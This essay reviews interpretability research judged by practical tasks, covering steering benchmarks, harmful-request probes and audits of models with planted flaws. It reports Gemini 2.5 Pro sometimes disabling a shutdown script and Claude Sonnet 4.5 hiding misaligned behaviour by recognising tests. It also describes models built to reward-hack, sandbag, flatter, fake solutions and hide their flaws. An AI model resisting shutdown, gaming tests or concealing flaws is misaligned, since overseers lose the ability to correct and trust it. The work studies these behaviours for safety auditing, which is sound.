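### Choosing a problem before a tool

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start with a "North Star", a real goal such as catching a model that secretly works against its developers. They would then choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models, and ask whether success at it would convince them that they had made progress towards the goal. The paper also recommends trying the simplest methods first and building something complicated only if those fail.

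Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gives an example in which a simple method was enough and nobody had to look inside the model. In an experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. In later tests by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted.

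Simpler methods sometimes fail. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its usual tests found misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, because the model had become good at recognising tests. The model could also detect text written by language models, which ruled out most simple ways of making the tests more realistic. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

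This is the best case for looking inside models, because an auditor who relied on the original tests would have badly misjudged the model. It isn't conclusive, because the direction might also have carried concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%. Nanda's team doubts this but says researchers should check. The technique, known as steering, also explains very little, since it let auditors see how the model behaves when it is less aware of a test, but not why it behaves that way.

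Some researchers object that judging interpretability by such tasks will discourage work aimed at understanding models. Studying a model's internals takes more work than prompting it. If every method has to beat prompting on a current task, work that reveals how a model functions but improves no score will lose its funding, and we may learn nothing about the model from the methods that remain. The scores can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could pass a test but miss any competent liar. *Balancing rigor and utility* supports the pragmatic approach but describes this as its main risk.

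Nanda's team partly answers the objection, because it counts making correct predictions about a model as a proxy task. Lindsey's team, which Nanda's team admires, follows its curiosity during a project and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The objection is a good reason not to apply one test to the whole field, and comparisons with prompting don't weaken Bau's case for curiosity. But an auditor with a week to examine a model has no reason to choose a worse tool because it came from deeper research.

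### Steering a model towards a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a language model bring a given concept into its answers. They took 500 concepts at a time from lists of labelled SAE features and tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

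score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | How it works | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
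|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tell the model to include the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Train a small adjustment to the activations | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | Train a small addition to the model's weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Learn one direction for both jobs from examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
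| SAE | Use the feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen from examples | Use the feature that best separates labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |

SAEs did badly at both detection and steering, even though the concepts came from their own feature lists. The last row suggests that the labels were part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose features by testing them on examples, detection improved greatly, but steering didn't improve at all. This means that a feature that reliably detects a concept can still be a poor way to make the model produce it.

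Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that SAEs needed better labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active in posts with a particular tag. They kept about 50 of the best matches from each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several forums, the features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but prompting still did better.

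The comparison with LoRA unfairly favors the SAEs. LoRA was scored on the original concepts, while the SAEs were scored on topics that Jørgensen and Hansen selected because a feature matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics, which suggests that they were easier. The original LoRA score was also low. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA with the smaller Gemma model on AxBench's 500 concepts, compared with about 0.64 in the original paper.

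Jørgensen and Hansen say it may seem unfair to compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with prompting, because developers train models to follow prompts. The comparison may be unfair, but a developer who wants a model to talk about baseball will still use a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen largely agree, and describe steering with features as controlled damage that makes the model less useful in products. They think steering is more valuable to researchers, who can use it to test whether a feature's label is right.

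Studying how prompting works led to a steering method that competes better with it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's activations at each word of its answer. The prompt changes them a lot at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods add the same amount everywhere. They trained a simple steering method to imitate this uneven pattern, and it beat existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. This is some evidence against the worry about crowding out, because a benchmark on which the field's methods did poorly gave researchers a reason to find out what prompting does inside the model.

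Performing as well as a prompt doesn't make a steering method useful to someone who already has a prompt that works. A developer might want steering where users can override the prompt with their own instructions, but AxBench doesn't test that. AxBench also evaluates each method at its best strength for each concept. According to *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), earlier steering benchmarks didn't directly test whether a method stays reliable when its settings are fixed, as they would be in a product. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that AxBench's concepts are often very fine-grained. Few developers are likely to need most of them.

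### Detecting harmful requests

A company that runs a chatbot has a clearer need, which is to notice when a user asks for help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on this task in 2025. They expected them to do well on unfamiliar kinds of request, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

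The researchers compared it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights learned from labelled examples. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some disguised in new ways. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, on the same scale as AxBench's detection score. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. One using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

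The SAE seems to discard information that the task needs. A linear probe trained on the SAE's rebuilt activations scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts than the original probe. It ranked a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about 50 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with at most 1 for the original probe.

The SAE did help the researchers in a way they hadn't planned. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless prompts in their data included questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts. Here the SAE revealed a problem that developers needed to know about and could check in the data.

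Even this use may not require an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could detect accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well as SAEs. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they found a strong alternative for comparison.

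Nanda's team, which includes several of the Google DeepMind researchers, concluded that it had spent much of 2024 on the wrong measure. It had been trying to make SAEs rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features, without knowing how accurate they had to be for any purpose. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML in 2026, shows that this measure can be a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true features. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading types of SAE captured about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

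The team stopped prioritizing research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but still considers them a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for. If a developer already knows what she wants to detect, she can collect examples and train a probe. An auditor often doesn't know what might be wrong, so SAEs should be more useful to her.

### Looking for a planted flaw

In an auditing exercise, some researchers plant a flaw in a model and others, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known example in 2025, using a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams discovered the goal. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Nanda's team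 counts the exercise among the cases where SAEs helped to extract a hidden goal.

It is hard to tell how much the SAEs helped. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a small fraction of the documents the teams received were obviously suspicious, and some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Searching text doesn't require looking inside the model, and a real auditor may have no such documents to find. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a 1 in 4 chance that it was the team with less access.

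In another exercise, Jordan Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Querying the models wasn't enough to identify them. Tools that examine a model's internals might help, but this result doesn't show that they would have succeeded.

Auditing exercises with people are hard to repeat, because participants who have learned the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent do the auditing. They planted 14 flaws, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each flaw, they trained some models on conversations that displayed it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total.

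The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the flaw. It audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Audits that found the flaw |
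|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three other ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| One of the same three, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked entirely through the model's text. The five that used its internals, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and two kinds of steering, helped with some models and hurt with others. When the flaw came from documents and the concealment was weaker, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the flaw came from conversations and the concealment was weaker, the rate was about 34% with or without them. When the concealment was stronger, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for documents and 3.8 for conversations. Averaged over the four kinds of model, they had about zero effect.

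These averages include some successes. One planted flaw was a bias against AI regulation that appeared only when users discussed specific laws. On one version of the model with this flaw, the agent found it in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government gave it leads. But with each of two text-based tools that used a helper, the agent found the flaw in 15 of 16 audits.

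### When the user is a machine

The agent in these audits is the tool's intended user. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". While developing the tools, they had used a quicker stand-in for a full audit, judging whether a tool's output was informative about the flaw. This test can mislead in much the same way as ratings from crowd workers.

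The agent ignored one of the prompting tools in two thirds of the audits where it was available. At other times, a tool distracted the agent. When it had records of earlier test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and half of those audits went into testing ideas taken from the records. Steering towards honesty often made models claim to have faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

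The agent also had trouble turning evidence into the right guess. When it audited the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAE revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never looked for the faked solutions. It had to think of the right possibility among thousands, while the auditor in the simulated SAE audit by Guo and colleagues only had to choose between two, so a hint that would have been enough for that simpler task wasn't enough here.

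The gain from adding a helper is some of the best evidence in this dispute for designing tools around a particular user. The agent did no better with the three prompting tools in their basic form than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues then adapted the tools to the agent's weaknesses by having a second AI write the varied prompts that the agent wasn't writing, and success rose by 17 to 23 points. Some of this gain may come from extra computing, because each audit ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), and the second AI's work didn't count towards this limit. A fairer test would give the unaided agent the same total amount of computing.

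A stronger agent might not need a helper and might make better use of an SAE's hints. Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve. An expert human might also have recognised what the programming features meant. The results therefore apply to one small model from 2025, and any company that uses agents as auditors would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the agent.

The general reviews from 2026 don't settle the question either. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect more than 200 papers on using knowledge of a model's internals to improve it. That shows how much interest there is, but a method can improve a model and still do worse than a simpler one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They argue that behavioural tests can't be relied on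 to catch a model that deceives its developers, but they write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures those tests miss. They also list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

### Auditing models that may have no flaw

All 56 models in AuditBench had a flaw, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An auditor at a company, however, has to decide whether to approve a model, and most of the models she sees may be fine. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a serious flaw. With her usual methods, she finds 5 of the 10 and wrongly suspects about 5 of the other 90. With a new tool, she finds 6 but wrongly suspects 14. The tool would look like an improvement on AuditBench, but she would have to investigate about nine more false alarms to catch one more flaw. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the flaw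 could do and how much a delay would matter.

A decisive comparison would therefore include models without flaws. It would ask auditors to approve each model, hold it back or request a specific repair, and would score each outcome. It would randomly assign auditors to three equal groups, all with chat, the best text-based tools, and the same time and computing. One group would have nothing else, one would also have a tool that reads the model's internals, and one would also have a placebo, such as real SAE features from an unrelated model. If the placebo did as well as the real tool, the benefit would come from having something new to think about, and a list of random topics might work equally well.

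Agents could run most of the audits. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of flaws found would take about 390 independent audits of flawed models in each group. AuditBench ran more than that for each tool but reused the same 14 flaws, so the new comparison would need many more kinds of flaw. Human teams could audit a smaller sample to check whether the tools that help agents also help people.

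The comparison for developers could be simpler. Researchers could plant patterns in training data, like the accidental question-mark pattern in the Google DeepMind study, and measure how long developers take to find them with an SAE, with a linear probe, or by reading examples.

The hardest part would be finding realistic flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a deliberately planted flaw may be easier to find than one that emerges during ordinary training, because planting it changes only a small and readable part of the model. AI companies are in the best position to solve this. Whenever they discover a flaw their own audits missed, they could keep a copy of the unrepaired model and later give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is.
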